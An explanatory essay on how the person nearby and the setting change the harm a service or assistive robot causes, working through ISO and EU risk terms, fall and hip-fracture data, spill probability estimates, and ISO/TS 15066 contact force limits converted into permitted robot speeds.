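# How the person nearby and the setting change the harm a robot does

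## Hazard, harm and risk in assistive and service robots

Service robots do useful tasks for people outside industrial production, in places such as homes, hospitals, shops and offices. When something goes wrong, the harm a robot causes depends partly on who is nearby and where it is working. In February 2025, researchers at a US National Science Foundation workshop on safe AI gave the example of a robot spilling water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the house of a person who needs assistance.

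The spill example comes from the workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), which gives it one sentence and no analysis. The participants held different ideas of safety, but they agreed that the same unsafe action can be a small inconvenience in one context and a catastrophe in another. Most of these NSF-funded researchers came from control theory, cyber-physical systems and formal methods (the mathematical checking of systems against a specification), so the consensus is the judgement of people who build and verify such machines, without accompanying injury data. One problem they left open is how to write safety requirements that depend on context but that a computer can still analyse.

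### The machines

Service robots differ from industrial ones largely in the people around them. In *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft of April 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public or restricts its access, whereas people of any age or ability may use a service robot. The designer of a service robot therefore cannot assume that the people near it are trained adults, as the designer of a factory robot usually can. An assistive robot is a service robot that helps a person with daily activities they find hard or impossible.

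Fetch-and-carry robots bring objects to people. *Solving Service Robot Tasks* (2019) describes a competition task in which a robot had to find party guests without a drink, take their orders, collect the drinks from a bar and deliver them, even though the guests had changed places in the meantime. Feeding and dressing arms work much closer to the body. A feeding arm lifts a forkful of food to the mouth of someone who cannot raise a hand, and a dressing arm pulls a sleeve over a stiff elbow. A wearable robot straps onto the body and adds force to the wearer's movements, for example to help someone with weak legs stand up from a chair.

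Companion robots apply hardly any force, but they can still cause harm. One might remind a person with memory loss to take a tablet, and a wrong reminder could lead them to take one they shouldn't or miss one they need. Robot vacuum cleaners can trip people, though the draft revision of the service robot standard ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), leaves cleaning robots to other standards.

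Humanoid robots are new to the home. According to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), 1X already sells its humanoid NEO for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it. NEO's hands have touch sensors and force control for typical household tasks such as picking up a glass without crushing it. Vargas (2026) argues in *Home robots can already walk* that everyday chores still require reliable autonomy as well as good hands.

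### The vocabulary, on one cup of tea

Engineers who assess machines share a small set of terms. The general standard for these terms is ISO 12100, and ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025) is the draft of its next edition. The terms apply, for example, to a wheeled robot with one arm that carries a cup of hot tea from the kitchen to a person in an armchair.

A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. *Failing Gracefully* (2026), a paper on planning for robot failures, divides a household robot into its body, the object it carries and the contents of that object, because each can present a distinct risk. For the tea robot, these are the moving arm, the cup that can shatter and the tea that can scald. ISO also separates hazards that are present all the time, such as the heat of the tea, from hazards that appear unexpectedly, such as a wet floor after a spill.

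A *hazardous situation* is any circumstance that exposes a person to at least one hazard. When a robot carries a cup of tea across an empty kitchen, its arm and the tea are hazards, but there is no hazardous situation because nobody is exposed to them. The hazardous situation begins when somebody comes close enough for the arm or the tea to reach them, even if nothing spills. A *hazardous event* is the mishap, such as a wheel catching the edge of a rug and the cup tipping over.

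*Harm* is physical injury or damage to health, such as a scald. ISO leaves damage to property out of the standard, so the broken cup and the stained rug don't count. People who live with a robot can also lose privacy, dignity or independence. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, Mielnik (2026) mentions doubts about users' privacy that arise because remote operators will steer NEO at first. The machinery definition covers none of these losses, so an assessor who wants to include them has to add them explicitly.

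*Severity* is how bad the harm is if it occurs. National authorities in the EU grade it on four levels when they assess consumer products, under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/3173* (2024):

| Level | What the injury involves |
|---|---|
| 1 | First aid is enough, and the person usually recovers completely |
| 2 | Perhaps a visit to hospital; more or less full recovery within six months |
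| 3 | Normally a hospital stay; impairment for more than six months, or a permanent loss of function |
| 4 | Death or a threat to life, or a loss of limbs or function that leaves more than about 10% disability |

The severity level of a hot tea spill depends on the person as well as the tea. The Commission lists the type and behaviour of the user among the factors that may affect severity, along with the power of the hazard and the part of the body affected. An adult who jumps up and pulls a soaked sleeve away from the skin may need only cold water. Someone who cannot move that arm stays in contact with the hot cloth for longer and may need hospital treatment for the same spill.

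Assessors also differ over whether to grade the likely outcome or the worst one. ISO's definition of risk estimation refers to the likely severity. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016), which studies a robot that assists patients, defines severity as the effect of the worst case and rates a patient's fall caused by the robot as severe. The choice matters a good deal for the tea robot, because a healthy adult will most likely end up with a sore hand but could, in the worst case, slip on the wet floor and hit their head.

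The other component of risk is the probability that harm occurs. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) explains that ISO 12100 derives this probability from people's exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. *Exposure* is how often and for how long a person is within reach of a hazard. A technician who watches two test runs a week has little exposure, while a person whose robot brings every drink and meal to their armchair has a lot.

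*Possibility of avoidance* is whether the person can notice the danger and escape or limit it. Occupational Health & Safety's *A Simplified Method for Determining Residual Risk in RIA TR R15.306-2016* (2018) describes a robot safety method that grades avoidance by a person's ability to sense and escape a hazardous situation, with "not possible" as the worst grade. Somebody who sees the cup tilt and can push the chair back has a fair chance of avoiding a scald, but somebody who is asleep or cannot stand up without help has almost none. ISO's phrase also includes "limiting" harm, as when a carer in the next room cools the burn at once and keeps a bad scald from getting worse.

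*Risk* is the combination of the two halves, the probability of the harm and its severity. The EU method shows how the combination works in numbers. The assessor splits an accident into steps, estimates a probability for each, multiplies them, and looks up the product in a grid against the severity level. BAuA's *Safety Gate*, a guide from the German Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, works through the case of a hammer made of weak material. The head breaks at some point in the hammer's life (1/10), a piece flies at the user (1/10), it hits the user's head (1/3), and there it hits an eye (1/20):

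1/10 × 1/10 × 1/3 × 1/20 = 1/6,000

Blindness in one eye is a level 3 injury, which the grid rates as a high risk at a probability of 1/6,000. At the same probability, a level 1 injury is a low risk, a level 2 injury is medium and a level 4 injury is serious. The same product, with the same failure rate, can therefore have the lowest or the highest risk rating depending on who gets hurt.

Scores like these depend on the scales used to calculate them. *From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (2025) includes a risk table for a mobile robot on a work site, in which a worker's electrocution has the same severity grade as dust that makes the robot fail. Their final scores, 6 and 3, differ only because of their grades for frequency and possibility of avoidance. Grades on such a coarse severity scale could hardly reflect whether the tea lands on a technician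 or a frail patient.

### Who is vulnerable

A *vulnerable person* is someone whose age, illness, disability or dependence makes an event more likely to harm them, or makes the harm worse. The EU guidelines that BAuA explains sort consumers into three categories. Children up to three years old and people with extensive and complex disabilities are very vulnerable. Older children up to 14 are vulnerable, as are people who have reduced physical, sensory or mental capabilities or who lack experience and knowledge. Everyone else is in the third category.

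These categories show little about how a condition raises the risk, which varies by condition. Brittle bones increase the severity of an injury, so a bump that would otherwise bruise a wrist can break it. Dementia mostly makes harm harder to avoid, because the person may not understand a warning tone or may reach for the cup while the robot's arm is still moving. Small stature changes which part of the body the robot strikes, so an arm at the height of a tall adult's chest can hit a child in the face.

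Many states that last only hours or weeks can matter just as much as these lasting traits. A person who has just had a hip operation is slow to step aside, and a sleeping person won't notice the robot approaching. A parent carrying a baby can't see the floor well and has no free hand to break a fall, which could also injure the far more fragile baby. Warren Forensics says that severity should take into account the number of people the hazard could reach. The healthy adult who bought the robot will sooner or later be in one of these states, in the same house and with the robot on the same settings.

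EU guidance on product risk takes account of both the person and the setting. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/417* (2019), which set out the earlier version of the risk assessment method, notes that people who are not usually vulnerable can become so in specific situations, for example when a warning is in a language they do not understand. It also tells assessors to count people who happen to be near the product. For a robot at home, these could include a visiting grandchild or a neighbour at the door.

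Age in years is a poor guide to any of this. WHO's *Ageing and health* (2025) reports that some people of 80 have physical and mental capacities similar to those of many 30-year-olds, while others decline much earlier. BAuA's table mentions people over 65, but only those with some reduction in their capabilities.

*Pre-injury frailty and clinical care trajectory of older adults with trauma injuries* covers 2,862 injured patients at a single US trauma centre. All were at least 65, and their average age was 80, so an age cutoff of 65 would have put them all in the same group. The researchers used a short frailty score to classify them as robust, pre-frail or frail, then studied frailty as a predictor of what happened after the injury, holding age constant. Because every patient was already injured, this kind of study can inform estimates of severity but not of how often accidents happen.

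*Influence of frailty on short-term mortality in older patients with multiple trauma* notes that older patients often fare worse than younger ones after injuries of similar severity, and names frailty, a loss of physiological reserve and of resilience to stress, as one of the major reasons. Age therefore still gives some information about a large group of people, but rather little about any one person.

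Assessing the robot only for the most vulnerable person in the house is not enough. The Commission warned in 2019 that such a person may be so unlikely to suffer the accident that somebody less vulnerable runs the higher risk. For example, a bedridden woman whose door the tea robot never passes is at less risk from it than a healthy carer who crosses its path twenty times a day.

Whether a risk is acceptable also depends on the setting. ISO defines *tolerable risk* as the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. The workshop's sentence about the spilled water leaves open which of these quantities change with the person and the place, by how much, and what this should mean for a robot's safety requirements.

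## Why one spill of water can be trivial or grave

Suppose a robot tips a glass of water onto a smooth floor. In a laboratory, the person nearby might be a healthy technician of 25, with colleagues in the room and a mop in the cupboard. In a private home, it might be a woman of 84 who walks with a frame, lives alone and cannot bend to dry the floor. A serious injury follows only if somebody steps in the puddle, slips, falls and lands badly. The outcome then depends on how soon help arrives and how well the person recovers.

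The setting has the most influence on whether anybody steps in the water. In the laboratory, a colleague will probably mop it up within minutes. At home, it may stay there until it dries, perhaps on the only route from the armchair to the bathroom. Once somebody steps in it, the person matters more. A young adult is often strong and quick enough to recover from a slip, and most falls that do happen don't break young bones.

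The probabilities below are assumptions that show how these differences multiply. Each one supposes that the event in the row above has already happened.

| Event | Laboratory | Home | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps in the water before anyone mops it up | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |
| That person falls | 0.05 | 0.2 | 4 |
| The fall causes a serious injury | 0.005 | 0.1 | 20 |
| All three | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 100 | 800 |

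On these assumptions, the spill at home is 800 times as likely to end in a serious injury as the one in the laboratory. The slower clean-up accounts for a factor of 10, and the woman's balance and bones account for a factor of 80 (4 × 20). If the two people swapped places, the technician's chance of a serious injury would be 1 in 8,000 in the woman's home, and the woman's would be 1 in 1,000 in the laboratory.

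### Replacing the assumptions with data

University students are a reasonable stand-in for the technician. Cho, Heijnen and colleagues (*Falls in young adults*, 2021) emailed 325 students every day for 16 weeks to ask whether they had slipped, tripped or fallen. About 6% of slips ended in a fall, close to the assumed 5%. The students described 300 falls in detail. Of these, 43 caused some injury, but only three (1%) caused a concussion or a fracture, which is twice the assumed rate.

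Most of the students' falls on slippery surfaces happened outdoors, so the 6% may be too low for a puddle on a smooth indoor floor. *Biomechanical Mechanisms of Improved Balance Recovery to Repeated Backward Slips* cites an experiment in which a safety system had to stop a fall in 9 of 24 slips.

Estimates for older people vary much more. *Fall prevention interventions for older community-dwelling adults* puts fractures at about 10% of falls, which matches the assumption for the home. In *Economic evaluation of a group-based exercise program for falls prevention*, only 2.5% of 1,448 falls caused a fracture, though people who join an exercise trial are probably fitter than average. *Injuries from falls by older adults in long-term care captured on video* lies in between, with serious hip or pelvis injuries in 1.9% of falls and serious head injuries in 1.5%.

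The 10% figure looks high. According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), one in ten falls among older adults causes an injury that restricts activity for a day or needs medical attention. Nearly every fracture would count as such an injury, so fractures alone can hardly reach 10%.

Putting these figures into the calculation narrows the gap between the two places, but a large difference remains:

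| Inputs | Laboratory | Home | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 100 | 800 |
| Student data for the laboratory; 10% of falls at home cause serious injury | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 100 | 333 |
| As above, but 2.5% of falls at home cause serious injury | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 400 | 83 |
| As above, and a slip is no more likely to end in a fall at home (6% in both places) | 1 in 33,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 25 |

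The most cautious version still gives a ratio of 25, which is a factor of 10 from the assumption about mopping multiplied by 2.5 from the injury data. A higher chance of falling on a truly slippery floor would raise both results but leave the ratio unchanged, as long as it applied equally to both people.

Other evidence suggests that 2.5 understates the effect of frailty. *Falls in young, middle-aged and older community dwelling adults* cites a trauma study with a fall injury rate of 6% for frail older people and 0.4% for 40-year-olds, a ratio of 15. But if that rate counts injuries per person, it also reflects how often each group falls.

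It is also unclear how well general data on falls apply to spills. Slipping caused 8.5% of the falls in *Circumstances and outcomes of falls among high risk community-dwelling older adults*, but slippery floors made up 36% of the causes that older Koreans gave in *Fall characteristics among elderly populations in urban and rural areas in Korea*. *Prevalence and Risk Factors of Unintentional In-Home Injuries in Older Adults* found that frail people also fall where there is nothing to slip on, when they suddenly lose strength.

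Falls from slips may be unusually harmful. *Severity of Unconstrained Simultaneous Bilateral Slips* reports that slips cause about a quarter of falls but as many as half of the injuries from falls. If slips do cause half of the injuries, a fall from a slip would be twice as likely to injure someone as the average fall.

A small difference in risk per spill adds up when many robots share a fault. *Science of Safe AI* lists scale as another part of the context that determines harm, and gives the example of a fleet of vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. If a faulty gripper caused one spill a year in each of 10,000 homes like the woman's, a 1 in 400 chance of serious injury per spill would mean about 25 serious injuries a year. The same number of laboratory spills would cause roughly one serious injury every three years.

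### Falls, hip fractures and time on the floor

Over 14 million Americans aged 65 and older, or one in four, report falling each year, according to CDC's *Older Adult Falls Data*. Among those who fall, 37% report an injury that needed treatment or restricted their activity for at least a day. This share is higher than the one-in-ten figure partly because it counts people, who may fall several times a year, rather than individual falls.

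Young people fall often too. Cho and colleagues emailed students daily for 16 weeks, and almost half fell at least once, although daily emails pick up minor falls that people would forget by the time of an annual survey. The age groups differ more in what a fall leads to than in how often they fall.

The National Safety Council's *Older Adult Falls* reports that 43,020 people aged 65 and older died from preventable falls in the United States in 2024. Over ten years, fall deaths rose 51% in this age group and 8% among younger people. Part of that rise comes from the growing number of older people, but the CDC also reports that the age-adjusted death rate rose 21% between 2018 and 2024, from 64.7 to 78.4 per 100,000.

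Hip fractures are among the gravest common results of a fall. Nearly 319,000 older Americans are hospitalized with one each year, and falls cause 88% of emergency visits and hospital admissions for hip fractures. *Global Epidemiology of Hip Fractures* (Sing, Lin and colleagues, 2023) covers patients aged 50 and older in 19 countries and regions. The share who died within a year ranged from 14.4% in Singapore to 28.3% in the United Kingdom. Among patients over 85 in northern Sweden, nearly half died within a year, according to *Factors associated with one-year mortality after hip fracture* (Olofsson, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025).

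Some of these patients would have died within the year anyway. To allow for this, *Femoral neck fracture increases 30-day mortality 16-fold and elevates mortality risk* (Larsen, Jensen and Elsoe, 2026) compared 3,246 Danish patients with people of the same age, sex and broad categories of illness who had not had this fracture. Within a year, 23.4% of the patients had died, against 4.2% of the comparison group. The gap of about 19 percentage points probably overstates the effect of the fracture itself, because the records did not measure frailty, and frail people are more likely both to break a hip and to die. The researchers warn against interpreting their results as causal.

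Many survivors never fully recover. *Epidemiology of Hip Fractures Due to Falls* cites studies in which 40% to 60% of surviving patients regained their earlier mobility within a year. The setting matters again during treatment. The National Hip Fracture Database's *Mind the Gap* (2026), an audit of hip fracture care in England, Wales, Jersey and Northern Ireland, concludes that where patients are treated affects their care and outcomes more than any other factor. HQIP, which commissions the audit, reports a fivefold difference in 30-day mortality between the best and worst hospitals.

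A fall can also do harm without breaking anything, if the person cannot get up. Clinicians call more than an hour on the floor a *long lie*. *Therapy options for those affected by a long lie after a fall* reports that people rarely stay down mainly because of injury, but often develop dehydration, hypothermia, infections and skin damage. Muscle can also break down, and the debris can harm the kidneys. *Challenges in the PREHOSPITAL emergency management of geriatric trauma patients* names falls as the most common cause of this muscle breakdown in older people, and reports that 69% of older people with the condition then suffer acute kidney injury in hospital.

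In *Inability to get up after falling, subsequent time on floor*, Fleming and Brayne (2008) followed 110 people over 90 for a year, most of them in Cambridge, England. Of the 66 who fell, 20 spent an hour or more on the floor at least once. Nobody who fell in a care home or hospital could get up alone, yet only 8% of those falls led to an hour or more on the floor, compared with 27% of falls in sheltered flats, where residents lived alone.

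People who had a long lie had about four times the odds of a serious injury, with a wide margin of error (1.2 to 14.8). The injury could cause the long lie, as when a broken hip keeps a person on the floor, or hours on the floor could make an injury worse. It is also uncertain whether long lies increase deaths. *Understanding The Scale, Impact, And Care Trajectory For Patients* (2026), a plan to study about 16,000 long lies in ambulance records, calls the existing evidence inconclusive because earlier studies were small and used different definitions.

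These figures make it possible to extend the spill calculation as far as death. In the filmed care-home falls, 33 fractures of the hip or pelvis amount to about 1.4% of falls. Combining this with the original assumptions for stepping in the water and falling, and with the Danish gap in deaths, gives:

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.014 × 0.19 ≈ 1 in 3,800

This estimate is rough and probably high, because it uses the fracture rate of care-home residents and attributes the whole difference in deaths to the fracture. By this estimate, a spill at home is almost nine times as likely to lead to a death as a spill in the laboratory is to lead to any serious injury.

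### Whether severity belongs to the action

The statement that the same spill can be trivial or grave rests on a short argument:

1. A robot in a laboratory and a robot in a home can make the same movement and spill the same amount of water on the same kind of floor.
2. Severity measures what happens to a person's health.
3. What happens to a person's health after a spill depends partly on the person and the place.
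4. Two spills can therefore differ in severity although the robots did the same thing, so severity is not a property of the action alone.

A critic could accept all the data on falls and still deny that severity changes, because the technician can also break a hip on a wet floor and die of it. If the possible outcomes are the same in both places, only their probabilities differ. The spill calculation seems to support this view, since it fixes the outcome at "serious injury" and multiplies three probabilities.

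The objection is arithmetically correct, because an assessor can always express a worse injury as a higher probability of some specific outcome, such as dying within a year or permanently losing the ability to walk. But in practice, assessors often stop at an earlier event, such as "a person slips and falls", and grade its severity. On the EU's four-level scale, a broken hip could be level 2, 3 or 4, depending on how well the person recovers.

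An assessor who gives all falls the same severity grade, and estimates only the probability of a fall, misses the difference between the technician and the woman. Worst-case grading can lead to the same mistake. Because a fall can kill anybody, every spill gets the top grade, so the difference between people has to show up in the probability of death. It matters little whether the severity grade or the probability accounts for the person's frailty, as long as one of them does.

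Another objection to the argument is that the two robots don't do the same thing. One wets a floor, while the other endangers a frail woman, which seems to be a different and worse action. People often judge human conduct this way. Firing a gun on an empty range and firing it into a crowd can take the same finger movement, but hardly anyone would call them the same act.

How finely to divide actions is partly a matter of choice, and this finer description is legitimate. But severity still depends on the person, because the description now includes her. If the woman goes to stay with her daughter for a week, the robot can tip the glass in exactly the same way without endangering her.

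How we describe a spill matters for blame and for design. A company that knows its robot drops cups and still sends it to a frail customer has done something worse than a company that sends it to a test bench. In design, a robot can follow a limit on how far it tilts a cup without knowing who is in the room, but it can follow a rule against endangering frail people only if it can detect that one is there.

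### Worse off than otherwise

Under the counterfactual comparative account, a common view in philosophy, an event harms a person if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been, and the size of the harm is the size of that difference. Larsen and colleagues used much the same logic when they compared patients who had broken a hip with similar people who had not.

This account explains why the spill can be much worse for the woman than for the technician. The technician gets wet shoes, but the woman may spend weeks in hospital and then move into care, when she would have gone on living in her own home if the water had not been spilled.

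However, the account can give the awkward result that the same injury harms a frailer person less. A technician who breaks a hip and never walks well again loses decades of easy walking, while a woman who could only manage ten metres with a frame has much less walking to lose. If she was likely to die within two years, she would also lose less time in a fatal fall. By contrast, in *When does annual geriatric hip fracture mortality revert to baseline?*, 24% of patients aged 65 died within a year of a hip fracture, against an expected 2%, and most of those who died would otherwise have had many years ahead of them.

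One reply is to give extra moral weight to losses that fall on people who are already badly off. This makes the harm matter more without making it larger, and it leaves open how much weight to add.

A better reply for risk assessment is to measure what the loss prevents the person from doing. The woman's ten metres may be what gets her to the toilet without help, and without them she might no longer be able to live at home. The technician could lose the same ten metres from his daily walk without noticing. The point about years of life still holds, since an assessor who counts only expected years lost will still rate a death at 84 below a death at 25.

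If the woman would have slipped on her bathroom floor the next morning anyway, a strict comparison with what would have happened without the robot implies that its spill did her little harm. That seems wrong, because the robot's puddle broke her hip. Averaging over many similar households mostly avoids this problem. The comparison can also count in the robot's favour, since without the robot she would have to carry the glass herself, with a walking frame, and might well spill more often.

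### When the laboratory is the more dangerous place

US labour statistics for 2020 include 50,100 cases in which a worker slipped, fell on the same level and missed days of work. Still, a puddle on an ordinary laboratory floor is usually the milder case. It becomes the more serious one if the robot spills the same glass of water beside high-voltage test equipment.

Suppose the chance that the water reaches a live part is 0.2, the chance that somebody touches the wet equipment before anyone cuts the power is 0.2, and the chance that the shock kills or seriously injures them is 0.5. These assumptions give:

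0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 in 50

That is twice the highest estimate for the woman's home and eight times the estimate of 1 in 400. The technician's good balance and strong bones offer almost no protection against an electric current. A cut-off that reacts to the leak would help far more. If it lowered the chance of touching live equipment from 0.2 to 0.01, the estimate would fall to 1 in 1,000.

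## How bodily frailty changes what a collision does

A robot can also injure somebody directly, by hitting them or by pinning them against a wall, a table or the back of a chair. Engineers who design robots to work beside people assume that such contact will eventually happen, so they set *contact limits*, the highest force or pressure a robot may apply to each part of the body. Today's limits come mostly from research on healthy adults of working age, but many of the people an assistive robot touches are neither healthy nor of working age.

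### Where the contact limits come from

The best-known limits are in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, report that ISO carried these limits over unchanged into its 2025 standard for industrial robot applications.

The specification sets a force limit in newtons (N) and a pressure limit in newtons per square centimetre (N/cm²) for each of 29 points on the body, from the middle of the forehead to the calf. Ten newtons is about the weight of a litre of water. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists force limits of 220 N for the thigh, 140 N for the chest and 65 N for the face. A robot must also stay within the pressure limit, because a narrow edge concentrates the same force on less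 skin.

These figures apply to *clamping*, when the robot traps a body part against something and keeps pressing. In an *impact*, the contact lasts less than half a second and the body part can move away. ISO sets the impact limits at twice the clamping limits, so a robot may hit the chest with up to 280 N. ISO does not raise the limits for the face and skull.

The assumption that people tolerate twice as much force in a blunt impact as in clamping began as an estimate. Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) tested it on volunteers in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* and found that the factor averaged 1.8 over the body. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.7, so doubling is about right overall but too high for some body parts.

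Under the specification, no unintended contact may go beyond the onset of pain, the point at which pressure becomes slightly painful. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* that the limit is based on pain because researchers lack accurate data on mild injuries and cannot ethically injure volunteers to get them, and because pain starts at a lower force than injury does. A robot that stays below the onset of pain should therefore injure nobody, provided that pain does come before injury.

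The pressure limits sit at the 75th percentile of measured pain thresholds, so three out of four of the people tested would already feel pain at the limit. The force limits come from injury data that researchers at the German Social Accident Insurance (DGUV) found by searching publications and databases, according to its page *Medical/biomechanical requirements*. They tied the permitted strain either to the onset of pain or to the onset of injury, which they define as swelling or a minor bruise.

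### Whose pain the limits measure

The pressure limits come from a University of Mainz study in which researchers slowly pressed a small metal block against 100 healthy adults until each person first felt pain. Behrens and colleagues repeated this test on a control group of 11 people, and the Mainz pressures were on average almost three times as high as the control group's. One of the Mainz results also looks inconsistent. A pressure of 335 N/cm² on the abdomen should take roughly 335 N of force, but the study reported 36 N. The pressure limits may therefore be too high even for healthy adults.

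Behrens and colleagues recruited 112 people of working age, which in Germany means 16 to 67. Doctors screened out anyone with a condition that could cause complications or distort the results. To imitate clamping, an operator turned a crank that pushed a metal block or a foam disc against the body, and the participant pressed a switch at the first pain. A pendulum imitated impacts by striking the same spot a little faster each time until the participant said stop. Participants wore sleep masks and headphones playing nature sounds so they would not tense their muscles before the blow.

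The tests covered 28 of the 29 points. The doctors excluded the neck muscle because a blow near the nerves there could have unpredictable consequences. For the breastbone, the researchers propose limits of 80 N for clamping and 110 N for impact, well below ISO's limits of 140 N and 280 N.

Even these limits depend on the mix of men and women in the workforce, which the researchers assumed to be 70% male. Women felt pain at lower forces on many parts of the body. For an all-female group, the researchers' model gives an impact limit of about 77 N at the breastbone.

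Three Korean studies tested only men. Park and colleagues pressed a metal block against 15 points on the bodies of 90 men aged 20 to 50. Pain began at average pressures ranging from 65 N/cm² over a nerve in the arm to 196 N/cm² on the back of the hand. Han and colleagues tested all 29 points on 40 men in their twenties, and kept pressing after pain began until the men could bear no more. For the later study *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), Han, Park and colleagues swung a 13 kg pendulum at the upper arms and thighs of 37 men aged 19 to 32.

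The table compares ISO's force limits with the forces at which three quarters of the participants had begun to feel pain, all in newtons.

| Contact | ISO limit | Behrens and colleagues | Han and colleagues, slow pressing | Han and colleagues, pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breastbone, clamping | 140 | 80 | 50 | – |
| Breastbone, impact | 280 | 110 | – | – |
| Upper arm, clamping | 150 | 100 | 59 | – |
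| Upper arm, impact | 300 | 110 | – | 168 to 272 |
| Thigh, clamping | 220 | 140 | 87 | – |
| Thigh, impact | 440 | 200 | – | 255 to 311 |

Every measured value is below the ISO limit, but the studies differ by factors of about 1.3 to 2.5, partly because their equipment differed. The German team strapped the body part down and hit it with a disc 3 cm wide, while the Korean team used a pendulum to strike arms and legs that were free to move. The pendulum's lower figures come from a wedge and its higher ones from a broad cylinder.

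None of these experiments included anyone under 16 or over 67, and the participants were unusually healthy. The 2022 study by Han and colleagues excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, stroke, heart disease, asthma, a metal joint, or disorders of the nerves, muscles or bones. Many people who need an assistive robot have several of these conditions.

It isn't clear whether people feel pain at lower or higher pressures as they age. In the study by Park and colleagues, men under 30 felt pain at pressures 3% to 33% lower than men over 30 did, but the older group had an average age of only 38. *The influence of contact body size on superficial and deep tissue pain* (Lucas, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) cites four studies as evidence that older people feel pain at lower pressures. Neither finding gives a pressure limit for a woman of 84.

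In *Safety Assessment of Rehabilitation Robots*, Bessler, Prange-Lasonder and colleagues (2021) warn that illness can change how people perceive pain and can suddenly restrict their movement. They add that medical robots fall outside the scope of ISO/TS 15066, so developers can borrow from it but cannot apply it directly. Patients are also often strapped to the machine for a whole session, while the industrial limits assume a single accidental contact. The review concludes that the field still needs limits on acceptable forces on patients' skin and joints.

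### From force to speed

A robot's controller cannot set the force of a collision in advance, but it can limit the robot's speed. To convert one into the other, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them:

v_max = F_max / √(μk), where 1/μ = 1/m_human + 1/m_robot

- v_max is the highest speed at which the robot may hit the person, in metres per second.
- F_max is the force limit for the body part, in newtons.
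- k is the stiffness of the body part, meaning the force needed to compress it by one metre if it behaved like a perfect spring.
- m_human and m_robot are the effective masses in kilograms, meaning the share of each body that takes part in the collision.
- μ is the reduced mass, which combines the two and is always smaller than either.

Zanella and colleagues derive the formula from the conservation of momentum and energy. When the robot touches the chest, it slows down and the chest speeds up until both move together. At that moment the tissue is most compressed and the force peaks. The tissue has by then absorbed ½μv² of energy, and a spring compressed with a force F stores F²/2k. Setting the two equal and solving for v gives the formula.

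For an adult's chest, F_max is ISO's impact limit of 280 N. Suppose the chest has a stiffness of 25,000 N/m and an effective mass of 40 kg, and the robot has an effective mass of 10 kg. The reduced mass is then 8 kg, and the permitted speed is 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s, about half a slow walking pace.

The stiffness and the masses are assumptions, but the stiffness and body mass can be checked against published results. Zanella and colleagues calculate a permitted speed of about 0.88 m/s at the chest for a robot arm with an effective mass of 5.5 kg. With the assumed stiffness and body mass, the formula gives 0.80 m/s for the same arm, so these two assumptions are plausible and slightly cautious.

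The next table shows what happens when the person changes and the robot stays the same.

| Person struck on the chest | F_max | m_human | Permitted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, ISO impact limit | 280 N | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s |
| Adult, force limit halved | 140 N | 40 kg | 0.31 m/s |
| Adult, impact limit proposed by Behrens and colleagues | 110 N | 40 kg | 0.25 m/s |
| Child, ISO impact limit | 280 N | 15 kg | 0.72 m/s |
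| Child, force limit halved | 140 N | 15 kg | 0.36 m/s |
| Adult who cannot move back, ISO clamping limit | 140 N | no recoil | 0.28 m/s |

Halving the force limit halves the permitted speed. However, the formula lets the robot hit a child faster than an adult, because a lighter body is pushed away more easily and less of the robot's energy goes into compressing the chest. The formula therefore protects a child only if the force limit is lowered as well. Even matching the adult's 0.63 m/s would require lowering the limit from 280 N to about 240 N. A less stiff chest would raise the permitted speed further.

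The same thing happens with a small, frail woman. She weighs less than the average worker, so the formula allows the robot to hit her ribs at a higher speed, even though they break more easily.

The formula also leaves out what happens to the person after the blow. At the moment of greatest compression, the adult's chest is moving backwards at about 0.13 m/s and the child's at 0.29 m/s. Someone with poor balance could fall after a push that hardly hurt and be injured by the fall.

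The last row of the table describes a person in a high-backed wheelchair or lying in bed. The body cannot recoil, so all of the robot's energy goes into the tissue, and the lower clamping limit applies. Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO lowers the force limit for clamping but does not change the masses in the calculation, which can make the permitted speed too high. In the chest example, ISO's approach permits 0.31 m/s and the correct one 0.28 m/s. The difference is larger for hands and arms, because they are light and normally recoil a lot.

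### Height and the part of the body that is struck

A video filmed in June 2026 shows a humanoid robot kicking a child in the chest. The same kick would have hit an adult much lower on the body. The middle of a 1.1 m tall child's chest is about 80 cm above the floor, level with an adult's upper thigh.

ISO's impact limit is 440 N for the thigh and 280 N for the chest. A blow that is just acceptable on an adult's thigh therefore exceeds the chest limit by more than half, and even the chest limit was meant for adults. The difference nearly disappears when engineers convert the limits into speeds. For a light research arm, Zanella and colleagues calculate about 1.5 m/s for both body parts. ISO assigns the thigh the full weight of the body, because a standing person cannot pull the leg back, and this offsets the higher force limit. A designer who looks only at permitted speeds could miss the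 difference in force limits.

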